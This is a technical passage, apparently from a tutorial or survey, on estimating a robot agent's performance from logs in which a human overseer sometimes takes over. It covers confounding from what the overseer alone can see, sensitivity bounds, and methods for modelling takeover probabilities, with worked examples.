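So hidden information biases the estimate only if it is related both to the overseer's decision and to the agent's prospects.

Logged history, such as the previous controller or a recent stall, does no harm once the gate includes it, because it is then no longer part of u.

Unlogged causes of takeover do not bias the estimate if they are unrelated to the outcome. Suppose an overseer watches several robots, is busy half the time, and takes over on 10% of decisions when busy and 50% when free. If the agent succeeds 65% of the time either way, the covariance between the takeover probability and the agent's success rate is 0, and the average gate of 0.3 gives the right answer. Busy spells tend to last, so over several steps the gate should also depend on the logged history of who was in control, as with any gate that has memory.

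Workload can also be correlated with the outcome. If a bad batch of parts makes all the robots struggle at once, the overseer is busiest when the agent does worst. Suppose the agent succeeds 40% of the time with a bad batch and 90% with a good one, and the overseer is busy exactly when the batch is bad. The covariance is 0.05, and the estimate is 0.65 − 0.05/0.7 = 0.58, which is too low.

Signs of danger that only the overseer sees usually bias the estimate upwards, because they make a takeover more likely when the agent is likely to do badly. Namkoong and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine, where doctors act on what they see and hear at the bedside, much of which is never entered in the patient's electronic record.

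### A hidden hazard

Suppose that a hazard is present in half of all attempts and that only the overseer can see it. The overseer takes over with probability 0.9 if there is a hazard and 0.1 if there is none. The agent earns 0 with the hazard and 1 without it, so its true value is 0.5. In 100 attempts, the expected counts are:

| | Hazard | No hazard | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 50 | 100 |
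| Overseer takes over | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Agent keeps control | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Agent's successes | 0 | 45 | 45 |

The analyst sees only the last column. The takeover rate is 0.5, so each attempt under agent control gets the weight 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimate is 45 × 2/100 = 0.9. The correct weights are 1/0.1 = 10 for the five attempts with a hazard and 1/0.9 = 1.11 for the 45 without one, so the correct estimate is 45 × 1.11/100 = 0.5. The analyst's takeover rate is exact, so the error does not come from a badly fitted gate. A larger log would narrow the confidence interval around 0.9 without correcting the error.

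The problem doesn't show up in the log either. In a world with no hazard, where the agent succeeds on 90% of all attempts and the overseer takes over half of them at random, the expected log would be the same: 50 takeovers, 45 successes and 5 failures. Yet the agent's value is 0.9 in that world and 0.5 in the one with the hazard. The two worlds differ in how the agent would have done in the 50 attempts that the overseer took over, which the log doesn't record. The human's results in those attempts don't show how the agent would have done.

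The hazard also biases learning rules that never use the takeover probability. Suppose that the agent always pushes, and that after a takeover the human always lifts and succeeds 70% of the time, hazard or not. In the log, pushes succeed 90% of the time and lifts 70%, so Q-learning learns to push, even though pushing actually succeeds only 50% of the time. The earlier guarantee for Q-learning assumed that a given state and action have the same outcomes whoever is in control, and the hazard violates that assumption.

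### Bounding the damage

Even if the analyst can't tell from the log how much the overseer knew, they can use sensitivity analysis to work out how much the answer would change for a given amount of hidden knowledge. A common version, Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model, limits how far hidden information can shift the odds of a decision from their logged average.

Let e = 1 − ḡ be the average probability that the agent keeps control and e(u) = 1 − g(u) the probability given the hidden information. For a cap Λ of at least 1, the model assumes that

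1/Λ ≤ [e(u)/(1 − e(u))] / [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Λ

The analyst weights by 1/e but should weight by 1/e(u). The ratio of the correct weight to the one used is W = e/e(u). Since 1/e(u) = 1 + (1 − e(u))/e(u), and the cap keeps the odds (1 − e(u))/e(u) within a factor Λ of (1 − e)/e,

e + (1 − e)/Λ ≤ W ≤ e + Λ(1 − e)

*Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) combines these limits with the requirement that W average 1 over the attempts in which the agent kept control. This requirement holds because, with the correct weights, those attempts represent all attempts. The agent's value is the average of W times the outcome over the same attempts.

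In the hazard example e = 0.5, so with a cap of 3, W lies between 0.5 + 0.5/3 = 0.67 and 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Of the attempts under agent control, 10% failed. The estimated success rate is lowest when those failures get the largest weight, 2. They then account for 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 of the total weight, which leaves 0.80 for the successes. The estimate is highest when the failures get a weight of 0.67, which leaves 1 − 0.067 = 0.93. The interval is therefore 0.80 to 0.93, which does not contain the true value of 0.5.

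With a cap of 9, W lies between 0.56 and 5. Failures can then make up as much as half the total weight, which gives a value of 0.50, or as little as 0.056 of it, which gives 0.94. The true value is exactly at the lower end, 0.50, because the hazard reduces the odds that the agent keeps control from 1 to 0.1/0.9, a factor of 9, which equals the cap.

| Cap | Limits on W | Interval for the agent's value |
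|---|---|---|
| 1 (nothing hidden) | 1 to 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.67 to 2 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.56 to 5 | 0.50 to 0.94 |
| none | 0.5 and above | 0.45 to 0.95 |

One can check the last row without weights. If the agent would have failed in all 50 attempts that the overseer took over, its value is 45/100, and if it would have succeeded in all of them, its value is 95/100. Such bounds, which assume only that the reward has a lowest and a highest value, go back to the economist Charles Manski. The 2025 thesis *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* compares them with capped models and develops bounds for sequences of decisions that hold however strong the hidden influence is. These bounds tend to be wide, but they are narrower when the overseer takes over less often. If the overseer takes over on 2% of attempts, the interval for a single decision is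 0.02 wide.

Analysts set the cap by judgement, and Bruns-Smith and Zhou stress that the data cannot test it. One common method they describe is to measure how far a logged variable shifts the odds. If smoking has an effective cap of 1.5 in a medical dataset, an analyst who doubts that any hidden variable has twice its explanatory power can use 3. Takeovers may need much larger caps, because overseers are there to react to danger. Suppose an operator takes over on 2% of steps overall but on 25% of steps with a tilted card. The tilt shifts the odds of a takeover by a factor of (0.25/0.75)/(0.02/0.98), about 16. If hidden signs of danger affect the operator as strongly as visible ones, a cap of 3 is far too low.

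It can be easier to ask how large the cap must be before a conclusion fails. In the example, the lower bound is 0.95 − 0.05Λ for any cap Λ up to 9. If the agent needs a value of at least 0.6 to go into service, it qualifies for any cap up to 7. Namkoong and colleagues call this threshold the design sensitivity.

### Many decisions

The bias from an overseer's hidden knowledge can build up over a long episode. Namkoong and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin that decides the outcome of each episode regardless of the actions taken, and also slightly shifts the odds of every decision. In a takeover version, the coin makes each attempt easy or hard. The agent always succeeds in easy attempts and always fails in hard ones, and it keeps control at each step with probability 0.59 in easy attempts and 0.41 in hard ones. The odds of keeping control differ by a factor of only about 2 per step,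 and the probabilities by about √2. After ten steps, however, easy attempts are about 2⁵ = 32 times as common as hard ones among the attempts without a takeover. The weighted estimate of the success rate is then about 32/33 = 0.97, but the true value is 0.5.

Bounds that allow for the worst case separately at each step widen just as fast. With a takeover rate of 2% and a cap of 3, W can reach 0.98 + 3 × 0.02 = 1.04 at each step, so the product can reach about 50 over 100 steps. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this divergence grows with the horizon. Researchers have therefore restricted the hidden variable in one of two ways.

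#### Hidden influence on one decision

Namkoong and colleagues allow the hidden variable to affect a single decision at a known time, such as the choice of antibiotics when a patient arrives. Their cap, Γ, compares the odds in two hidden situations with each other rather than with the average, so its values are larger. In the hazard example, the odds that the agent keeps control are 9 to 1 without the hazard and 1 to 9 with it, so the true Γ is 81.

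A crude lower bound divides all positive returns by Γ. With Γ = 9, it turns the estimate of 0.9 into 0.1. Their sharper method predicts the return the agent would have had in the attempts that went the other way. It fits this prediction to the attempts under agent control but penalises predictions that are too high Γ times as heavily as predictions that are too low. For a prediction f, the penalty in the example is

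0.9 (1 − f)² + Γ × 0.1 f², which is smallest at f = 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1Γ)

With Γ = 9, f is 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. With Γ = 81, f is 0.1 and the lower bound is 0.50, which is the true value.

They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with up to five treatment steps, to see whether giving antibiotics at the start was better than withholding them. With a true Γ of 5, their bounds supported antibiotics for caps up to 5.6, while the crude bounds did so only up to 1.75. In a simulation of speech therapies for autistic children, ordinary off-policy evaluation favoured the worse of two treatment plans when Γ was only 2, and the new bounds showed that this ranking could be wrong. They found that beyond ten steps the log contained too few episodes resembling the target policy. They did not address the case of several affected decisions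 because it leads to a much harder optimisation problem.

The restriction suits a takeover rule only if the overseer makes one real decision per attempt, such as whether to let the agent start, but most overseers in robot learning watch continuously.

#### Hidden influence without memory

The alternative is to let the hidden variable, such as a gust of wind, affect every decision but draw it afresh each time, independently of the past and the agent's actions. The logged states then behave as an ordinary decision process for any policy that ignores the hidden variable, but estimates of their transitions from the log are still biased.

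Kallus and Zhou use the same kind of cap as in the hazard example to bound the average reward per step over an unlimited horizon. Given a candidate visiting-time ratio ω(s) for each state, as in EMP, a linear program can check whether some hidden influence within the cap would produce these ratios. The bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is consistent with the log and the assumptions. Computing them exactly is practical only in small problems, so Kallus and Zhou use an approximate search. In a two-state random walk, a hidden variable moved the probability of one action between 1/4 and 3/4, and the interval for a cap of 3 contained the true value in every variant.

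*Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) handles a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last one and taking the worst case within the cap at each step. The method can also use a second cap on how far the hidden variable changes what happens next. This helps because, as the covariance formula shows, an overseer's strong reaction to a hidden sign does little harm if the sign hardly affects the agent's prospects. Without the second cap, the bounds could no longer show that the new policy beat the old one when the first cap reached 6 in one of four small test problems, and before it reached 3 in the others. In two of the problems, adding the second cap, however loose, preserved the conclusion at every strength of hidden influence tried.

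For a comparison with Namkoong and colleagues, Bruns-Smith let the hidden variable act at the first step only and gave each method the true size of its own cap. The lower bounds on the new policy's value were:

| Test problem | Estimate assuming nothing hidden | Namkoong and colleagues | Bruns-Smith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Graph | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| Mountain car | −15.7 | −64.5 | −16.0 |
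| Gridworld | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 |

Part of the gap could come from the different caps. When both methods used the same cap, the older bounds improved in the first two problems but remained unusable in the other two. Bruns-Smith attributes the gap mainly to the assumption that the hidden variable does not depend on the past.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou turned this approach into a method for large state spaces. It builds on fitted Q-iteration, which estimates the value of each action by repeated regression, starting from the last step. They replace the average outcome in the regression with a worst-case one:

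α × (average of all outcomes) + (1 − α) × (average of the lowest 1/(1 + Λ) of outcomes)

where α = e + (1 − e)/Λ is the smallest possible W. In the hazard example with a cap of 3, the lowest quarter of outcomes consists of the 10% that failed and 15% that succeeded, so it averages 0.6. The result is 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.6 = 0.80, as before. With a cap of 9, the lowest tenth is all failures, and the result is 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.50. The bound is exact when there are two actions and possibly loose when there are more. A gate has two options, so the takeover decision itself meets this condition.

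Suppose the agent has to get through five such steps in a row, each with a fresh hazard. Its true value is 0.5⁵ = 0.03, but the estimate that assumes nothing is hidden is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. A cap of 3 gives an interval of 0.8⁵ = 0.33 to 0.93⁵ = 0.71, and a cap of 9 gives 0.03 to 0.75. The interval is almost useless after five steps, even with memoryless hazards.

Their main test used hospital records of patients with sepsis, with a reward of 1 for leaving hospital and −1 for death. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration learned a treatment policy and estimated that its value was clearly positive for most patients. With a cap of just 2, the same policy's worst-case average value was slightly negative. With a cap of 3, even the policy chosen for its robustness had mostly negative worst-case values.

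#### Which assumption fits an overseer

A bent pin stays bent for the whole attempt, unlike a gust of wind, which is memoryless. Kallus and Zhou list a fixed trait of each individual among the cases that their assumption allows. Bruns-Smith instead treats fixed traits as the hard case, because earlier states then carry information about the trait and the logged states no longer form an ordinary decision process. That reading fits the bent pin, so memoryless bounds may be too narrow for such hazards. The assumption is at least partly testable, because if it holds, earlier states should not improve predictions of the next state once the current state and action are known. Bruns-Smith and Zhou note that this can be checked in the log. Passing the check would not reduce the uncertainty about the size of the cap.

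Later work mostly adds information or changes the goal. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) studies a simulated hopping robot whose thigh angle is visible to the agent that collected the data but not to the learner. A standard algorithm without the angle performed less than half as well as one with it. The proposed method uses the old data to design an extra reward that guides new learning, rather than treating them as a reliable source of values. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) returns to single decisions and studies how to transfer what is learned from a log in one domain to another. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting bounds when nothing better is available and acting only when the lower bound exceeds a set threshold.

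### Getting the missing information

Bounds give a worst case for the agent's value. To learn the value itself, the analyst needs data on what the overseer knew or on how the agent performs when the overseer wants to step in.

#### Logging what the overseer sees

If the log contains the hazard, the gate has two values, 0.9 and 0.1, and the weights of 10 and 1.11 remove the bias and recover the value of 0.5. The estimate is noisier, though, because the mean squared weight rises from 2 to 5.6. As a result, 100 attempts carry about as much information as 18 unweighted ones, compared with 50 before.

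A team might add a camera at the overseer's viewpoint, record sound, or ask for the reason after each takeover. Asking only after takeovers gives no data on the other steps, so it helps less than a sensor that always runs. Sensor errors also matter. If a sensor reports the hazard correctly 90% of the time, and the analyst treats its reading as the truth when estimating a gate for each reading, the estimate falls only from 0.9 to 0.74.

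A noisy sensor can still give the right answer if the analyst corrects for its errors. Of the 50 attempts under agent control, the sensor flags 9. If h is the number that really had a hazard, then

0.9h + 0.1(50 − h) = 9, so h = 5

The sensor flags 41 of the 50 takeovers, and the same calculation gives 45 hazards among them. Repeating it for the successes shows that the agent always fails with the hazard and always succeeds without it, so the agent's value is 0.5. This works because the sensor's readings depend on whether the hazard is present. If the sensor were right only half the time, h would drop out of the equation.

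*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) applies a more general form of this idea to sequences of decisions. It recovers the expected reward from logged states, actions and rewards, provided that the logged proxies for the hidden variable satisfy a similar invertibility condition. The sensor example also assumes that the sensor's errors are unrelated to the takeover, which would be false if the operator's arm blocked the sensor during takeovers.

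#### Withholding some takeovers at random

The most direct remedy is to log every press of the takeover button but ignore a random 20% of them, letting the agent continue. In the example, the overseer presses the button in 50 of 100 attempts. The system ignores 10 of these presses, and the agent succeeds in 1 of those 10 attempts. Attempts without a press get weight 1 and include 45 successes. Attempts with an ignored press get weight 1/0.2 = 5, so their one success counts as 5. The estimated success rate is (45 + 5)/100 = 0.5.

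The weights are correct whatever the overseer knew, because the designers set the 20% probability of ignoring a press themselves. The system should draw once for the whole attempt. If it drew again at each step and the overseer kept pressing for five steps, the probability of ignoring every press would be 0.2⁵, and an attempt in which that happened would have a weight of 3,125.

Withheld takeovers also allow a test of ignorability, which an ordinary log does not. In the same logged state, the agent succeeds in 90% of attempts when the overseer doesn't press and 10% when the overseer does. If the overseer's decision carried no information beyond the logged state, the two rates would be equal.

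Withholding takeovers allows real failures. In 100 attempts, the expected number is 14, compared with 50 if the agent ran without an overseer. Of the 14, 5 come from hazards the overseer missed and 9 from withheld takeovers. The standard error of the estimate is 0.067, compared with 0.05 for the unsupervised runs. Withholding takeovers may be worthwhile when a failure means a jammed memory card, but not when it means a car crash.

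A simulator avoids the harm. At each takeover, the software can copy the state of the simulation and let the agent continue in the copy, so every takeover yields an outcome for the agent and no weights are needed. The simulation must include the hazards that matter and the signs by which a person recognises them. If it leaves out bent pins, for example, it will estimate the agent's value in a world without them.

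Kallus and Zhou recommend using sensitivity analysis to guide further data collection, including randomised trials. For takeovers, this suggests that the overseer should first refrain from taking over in the low-stakes states where the interval for the agent's value is widest. Bruns-Smith and Zhou combine the old log with newly collected data in an algorithm that explores by acting on optimistic estimates of value. It caps each estimate with an upper bound computed from the log, so it avoids exploring options that the log already rules out. In their simulations, this algorithm learned faster than learning without a log, but using the log without allowing for hidden variables was worse than having no log.

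#### Comparing strict and lenient overseers

Court data have the same gap. A court learns whether a defendant would miss the court date only if the judge releases the defendant, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. One way around it is to compare judges who see similar cases but differ in strictness.

Suppose a second overseer is equally good at spotting hazards but takes over less often, in 18% of attempts with a hazard and 2% of those without. In 100 attempts, this overseer takes over 10 times, and the agent succeeds in 49 of the other 90. The agent's value must then lie between 0.49 and 0.59, even with no cap. With the stricter overseer's log alone, the range was 0.45 to 0.95.

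Assuming that the agent's successes without help fall linearly with takeovers gives a single estimate. They fall from 49 to 45 as takeovers rise from 10 to 50, or by one for every ten takeovers, so extending the line to zero takeovers gives 50 successes, the true value. The estimate is correct here because 10% of each overseer's takeovers were unnecessary. If the lenient overseer never made an unnecessary takeover and stepped in on 20% of hazards, the same calculation would give 0.51 instead of the true 0.50. The interval would be 0.50 to 0.60, which still contains the true value.

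Both calculations depend on assigning attempts to overseers at random, or at least without regard to difficulty. If the lenient overseer gets the easy jobs, the agent will look better than it is. The log must also identify the overseer. The assignment is an instrument, meaning that it affects the outcome only by changing the decision. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists instruments as one option when the logged variables are not enough.

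#### Using the overseer's intention

Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?*, treat the human's intended action as evidence about the hidden variable. In their simulated example, a physician chooses treatments based on a patient's hormone level, mood and wealth, while an automated agent sees only the hormone level. Even with a complete model of how patients respond, the agent does no better than choosing treatments at random, and the physician does worse. An agent that sees both the hormone level and the treatment the physician is about to give outperforms both. The physician's choice reveals something about mood and wealth, and the agent can use this information without making the same choice.

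The best policy with access to the human's intended action is never worse than the best policy without it. The two are equally good if the human decides only from variables that the agent observes.

In the hazard example, the button press plays this role. Without a press, pushing succeeds 90% of the time and lifting 70%. After a press, pushing succeeds 10% of the time and lifting still succeeds 70%. A policy that pushes unless the overseer presses has a value of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8. The best policy that ignores the button always lifts and has a value of 0.7.

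The 10% figure is difficult to obtain. If every press leads to a takeover, the log contains no cases of pushing after a press. Zhang and Bareinboim note that such quantities follow from a full causal model or from an experiment that records the human's intention and then randomises the action. Here, that experiment would mean withholding some takeovers. The approach also changes the question, because a policy that needs the button has a value only while someone is there to press it.

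## Estimating the takeover rule from data

After choosing the variables on which the gate may depend, the analyst uses the log's switch flags to estimate g, the probability that the overseer takes control at each step, given everything logged up to that point. Many standard methods predict events of this kind. Importance weighting is unusual in needing the probability itself, because the flag weight is 1/(1 − g). A model that only ranks steps from safe to risky is therefore not enough.

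### A classifier on the agent's steps

The takeover model uses only the steps where the agent had control just before. Each of these steps is labelled 1 if the human took over there and 0 if not. Steps where the human already had control go to a separate hand-back model. In the memory-card log, steps 0 to 3 give the takeover model the labels 0, 0, 0 and 1. Steps 4 and 5 go to the hand-back model, with the human keeping control at step 4 and returning it at step 5. Fitting one model to the raw flag, without the previous controller as an input, would count a 50-step takeover as 50 decisions to step in.

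Logistic regression is the simplest choice. It sets

ln(g/(1 − g)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the inputs x might be the tilt of the card, the agent's proposed action and the number of steps since the last progress. A neural network can replace the right-hand side. Either way, the fit minimises the log loss,

−Σ [G ln g + (1 − G) ln(1 − g)], summed over the steps

Suppose the model receives the same input at n steps and the overseer took over at k of them. The total loss on these steps is −k ln g − (n − k) ln(1 − g), which is smallest when g equals the observed takeover rate, k/n. If the overseer took over on 25 of 100 tilted cards, the best prediction is 0.25.

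The classifier is also a hazard model, the usual tool for data on the time until an event. The hazard at a step is the probability that the event happens there, given that it has not happened yet. If the overseer lets three steps pass with a hazard of 0.05 each and takes over at the fourth with a hazard of 0.25, the probability of that sequence is 0.95³ × 0.25 = 0.21. The negative logarithm of this probability is the summed log loss of the four steps, so fitting the classifier fits the hazard. The hazard also depends on how long a step lasts. A hazard of 0.05 per step becomes 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 over two steps, so an analyst who pools logs from robots with different control rates has to convert the hazards to a common step length first.

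Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, fitted a model of this family to a log of 7,435 episodes in which 120 people supervised a robot arm. The arm put shapes into holes of matching colour, sometimes aiming at the wrong hole or slightly off target, and people could push it onto a better course at any time. The log contains 3,585 corrections. A neural network received seven features of the motion at each time step, such as whether the gripper was heading straight for the goal, and predicted F(t), the probability that the first correction had come by step t. The hazard follows from it:

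g(t) = [F(t) − F(t − 1)] / [1 − F(t − 1)]

If F rises from 0.40 to 0.46 at a step, the probability of a first correction at that step is 0.06, but the takeover probability g for someone who has not yet intervened is 0.06/0.60 = 0.10. The network's F could fall from one step to the next, so some differences were negative, and Wang and colleagues set those to zero. A model that predicts g directly avoids this problem because its F is 1 minus the product of the factors 1 − g, which can never fall.

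Two of their choices suit their purpose of inferring what a person wanted the robot to do, but would cause problems in a gate. The network's input covered the whole planned movement, including the part after a correction that the robot never carried out, whereas a propensity may use only what had happened by the step it is estimated for. They also trained on equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected movements, which helps a classifier find rare events but raises the predicted probabilities. If takeovers occur on 8.4% of steps and the analyst discards agent steps until the classes are equal, the predicted odds are all too high by a factor of 0.916/0.084, or about 11. A step with a true takeover probability of 0.175 then gets a prediction of 0.70. Dividing the predicted odds by the same factor corrects them if the analyst discarded steps at random.

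### Calibration on held-out runs

A gate is calibrated if takeovers follow about 10% of the steps to which it assigns a probability of 0.10, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires runs that were not used to fit the gate. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so splitting individual steps at random would put near-copies in both sets and make the gate look better than it is. If the gate will be used with new operators, the held-out set should contain all the runs from some operators. Wang and colleagues split their movements at random, so the same person's corrections could appear in both sets, and their scores measure predictions for people already in the fitting data.

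The next table shows a check on 10,000 held-out steps, with invented figures.

| Mean predicted probability | Steps | Takeovers predicted | Takeovers observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8,000 | 160 | 155 |
| 0.10 | 1,500 | 150 | 160 |
| 0.40 | 500 | 200 | 110 |

Chance alone would make the counts vary by about 11 to 13, so the lower two groups agree with the predictions. In the top group, the observed rate is 0.22 instead of the predicted 0.40, so the agent's steps there would get a weight of 1.67, while the observed rate gives 1.28. A common correction fits two parameters, a and b, in ln(g′/(1 − g′)) = a + b ln(g/(1 − g)) on a second set of held-out runs. This keeps the ranking of the steps and corrects the predicted probabilities.

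Calibration over all steps is a weak requirement. A constant gate equal to the average takeover rate meets it, but weighting by that constant does not correct for when the overseer chose to take over. The gate needs to be calibrated within the groups that matter for the outcome, such as tilted cards and straight ones.

Calibration also has to hold over whole runs. In the earlier example of stalled and progressing attempts, a constant gate of 0.16 is perfectly calibrated step by step. But it implies that the agent keeps control for ten steps in 17% of attempts, while the logged share would be 42%. Comparing the predicted and observed shares of runs without a takeover therefore reveals when a gate leaves out part of the history, which a step-by-step table can miss completely.

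### Takeover as a comparison of two actions

Takeovers can be rare. Twenty attempts with one takeover each contain thousands of steps but only 20 takeovers, too few to train a flexible classifier on camera images. A structured model needs less data because it starts from an assumption about why people step in.

In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the overseer cannot see the robot's next action, as is usual with a moving arm. The overseer has an action a in mind and a belief π̂ about what the robot will do, which they call a mental model. Taking over costs effort, c. The overseer steps in if the intended action beats the expected value of the robot's action by more than c, give or take some normally distributed noise:

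P(G = 1 | s, a) = Φ(Q(s,a) − Σ π̂(a′|s) Q(s,a′) − c), summed over a′

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below x, so Φ(0) = 0.5. Economists and psychologists call this form a probit model.

The values Q are unknown, but a second assumption removes them. Suppose that the human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)). Then ln π_H(a|s) − ln π_H(a′|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′), because the constant of proportionality cancels. Averaging over the actions that the human might intend gives

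g(s) = Σ π_H(a|s) Φ(ln π_H(a|s) − Σ π̂(a′|s) ln π_H(a′|s) − c)

Suppose an operator intends to lift a tilted card 90% of the time and push it 10%, and expects the robot to push with probability 0.8. The log-probabilities of lifting and pushing differ by ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = 2.20. The advantage is 0.8 × 2.20 = 1.76 when the operator means to lift and −0.2 × 2.20 = −0.44 when the operator means to push. With c = 1, the takeover probabilities are Φ(0.76) = 0.78 and Φ(−1.44) = 0.075, so g = 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 0.075 = 0.71. With c = 2, g falls to 0.36.

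The formula uses the operator's belief about the robot's policy, not the policy itself. If the operator comes to believe that the robot pushes only 40% of the time, g drops from 0.71 to 0.41 at c = 1, even if the robot has not changed. For a fixed belief, the gate depends only on the state, so the agent's pushes and lifts get the same flag weight.

Korkmaz and Bıyık fit two neural networks, one for the policy and one for the mental model, with two losses. J₁ is the log loss of the takeover flag, with g from the formula. J₂ is the average of −ln π_θ(a_h|s) over the human's corrective actions a_h. Here π_θ is the robot's new policy, which also replaces π_H inside the gate. The total loss is J = 0.5 J₁ + 0.5 J₂. Steps without an intervention also shape the policy through J₁, since they suggest that the person found the robot's behaviour good enough.

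J₂ treats the logged corrections as typical of what the human would do, which conflicts slightly with the gate. In the tilted-card example with c = 1, an operator who intends to push rarely takes over, so pushes make up about 1% of the logged takeovers but 10% of the operator's intended actions. An analyst who needs π_H for a mixture weight should instead fit the product π_H(a|s) Φ(…) to the takeover steps.

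The effort cost c does not transfer between tasks. Korkmaz and Bıyık set it by hand, along with a spread σ, which changes the formula to Φ((advantage − c)/σ). The last column of the table below is calculated from their settings.

| Task | c | σ | Takeover probability if the human's action has no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander (simulated) | 3 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Pressing a button (simulated) | 150 | 200 | 0.23 |
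| Opening a drawer (simulated) | 60 | 75 | 0.21 |
| Inserting a peg (simulated) | 75 | 175 | 0.33 |
| Inserting a block (real arm) | 70 | 100 | 0.24 |

In the arm tasks, the model predicts that people take over at about a quarter of the steps even when their actions would be no better than the policy's. This may not harm policy training, but the prediction needs the calibration check above if it is used as a propensity.

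In the four simulated tasks, an expert program took over according to the same probit gate. With only 15 episodes in most tasks, MILE matched or beat all five alternatives. These results show that the method works when its model of the overseer is true, but not whether people behave that way. On the real arm, the task was to fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. A person supervised three attempts in each of six rounds, and the policy reached 80% success after four.

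The evidence about people comes from a study in which ten participants supervised the robot on the same block task. They first watched three attempts by the initial policy to learn what to expect, and they received no instructions on how often to step in. They intervened 30 to 40% of the time, so a rule that always predicts "no takeover" is right 60 to 70% of the time. The probit gate predicted interventions better than this rule and better than a plain neural classifier trained on data from earlier rounds. The classifier had only two episodes per round to learn from, and an assumption about motives should help most when data is scarce. A gate can predict better than these baselines even if its probabilities are all somewhat too high, so the study doesn't show whether the gate is calibrated.

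RLIF, a learning method that turns each takeover into a negative reward, has a simpler simulated overseer, which Teegavarapu and colleagues describe as a reaction to momentary suboptimality. Let a_ref be the action of a good reference policy and δ a threshold. The overseer responds to the robot's action a if

Q(s, a_ref) − Q(s, a) > δ

For a push at the tilted card, the shortfall is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A strict version of this overseer stops every push and no lifts when δ = 0.5, and stops nothing when δ = 0.7. This rule is a veto, so the takeover probability depends on the robot's action, whereas under the probit gate it depends on the overseer's expectation. If the log contains the robot's proposed actions, comparing those at takeover steps with those at other steps can distinguish the two rules.

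### Stalled progress

The Q-OIL study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tests whether people take over in reaction to single bad actions. Eight participants, all familiar with remote control of robots, each supervised one training run per task while a simulated arm learned with the method of Luo and colleagues. They supervised about 2,000 attempts in all. For each task, the researchers also trained a reference policy and used its estimated values Q\* and V\* as the benchmark.

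At takeover steps, the value of the robot's action relative to the best action, Q\*(s,a)/Q\*(s,a\*), was nearly the same as at other steps. Progress, the change in V\* over the previous k steps, differed for every participant and task, and takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a drop in V\*. Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers told them to use that criterion, the finding partly reflects the instructions.

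The corrections also give reason to doubt a takeover rule that only compares actions. Depending on the participant, the human's action had a higher Q\* than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections. Corrective actions implied an average of 3.16 times the optimal number of steps to the goal, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary human demonstrations, and 30% of the human-controlled stretches moved the task further from success. These results are compatible with the probit gate, whose Q represents the overseer's own judgement of value, but they mean that an analyst cannot substitute a well-trained critic for that judgement.

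Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about history using a real robot arm. Their seven-feature model predicted corrections better than one that used only the conventional measure of optimality. Removing the distance to the goal from the inputs improved predictions in several comparisons, while removing the feature for heading towards the goal worsened some predictions. People seem to respond more to whether the robot is getting closer than to how far it still has to go.

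Teegavarapu and colleagues turned their finding into the two-level gate described earlier, with takeover probability α after a stall and β otherwise. They searched windows of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds from −0.5 to 0.5 for a single setting to use across all tasks and participants. The best window was nine steps and the best threshold −0.158. Because the threshold is negative, the fitted gate counts a stall only when the value has fallen by more than 0.158 in nine steps, so a plateau does not count. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a fall from 0.80 to 0.64 means the robot has gone from about 22 steps short of success to about 44.

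They compared three gates on held-out data. Precision is the share of flagged steps at which a takeover occurred, and recall is the share of takeovers that fell on flagged steps. The last column gives F1, the criterion for the search, which is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

| Gate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Shortfall of the single action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 0.18 |
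| Progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 0.27 |

The progress gate is clearly the best of the three, but the standard is low. A rule that predicted a takeover at every step would have a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.15, not far below the F1 of the gate based on single actions. The progress gate's margin may also be somewhat inflated. Teegavarapu and colleagues describe both the tuning data and the test data as held-out, and if these were the same runs, the gate's settings were chosen on the data used to test it.

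### Does the choice of gate change conclusions?

Researchers often compare learning algorithms using a simulated overseer, because human supervision is slow. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether human supervision gives the same results. Four participants supervised six algorithms on two tasks, for a total of 48 training runs, with 8,000 robot steps per run on one task and 12,000 on the other. The team then repeated the comparison with the three gates as simulated overseers. When a gate fired, a partly trained policy with a success rate of about 50 to 70% took over, for a duration drawn from the shortest 75% of human takeovers.

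The ranking of the algorithms depended on the gate. Luo and colleagues' method did better under the random gate and worse under the action-shortfall gate, where HG-DAgger, a method that trains the robot to copy the corrections, did better. Under the progress gate, the ranking by final success rate matched the ranking with human takeovers, with a rank correlation of 1.0. The match was weaker under the other gates.

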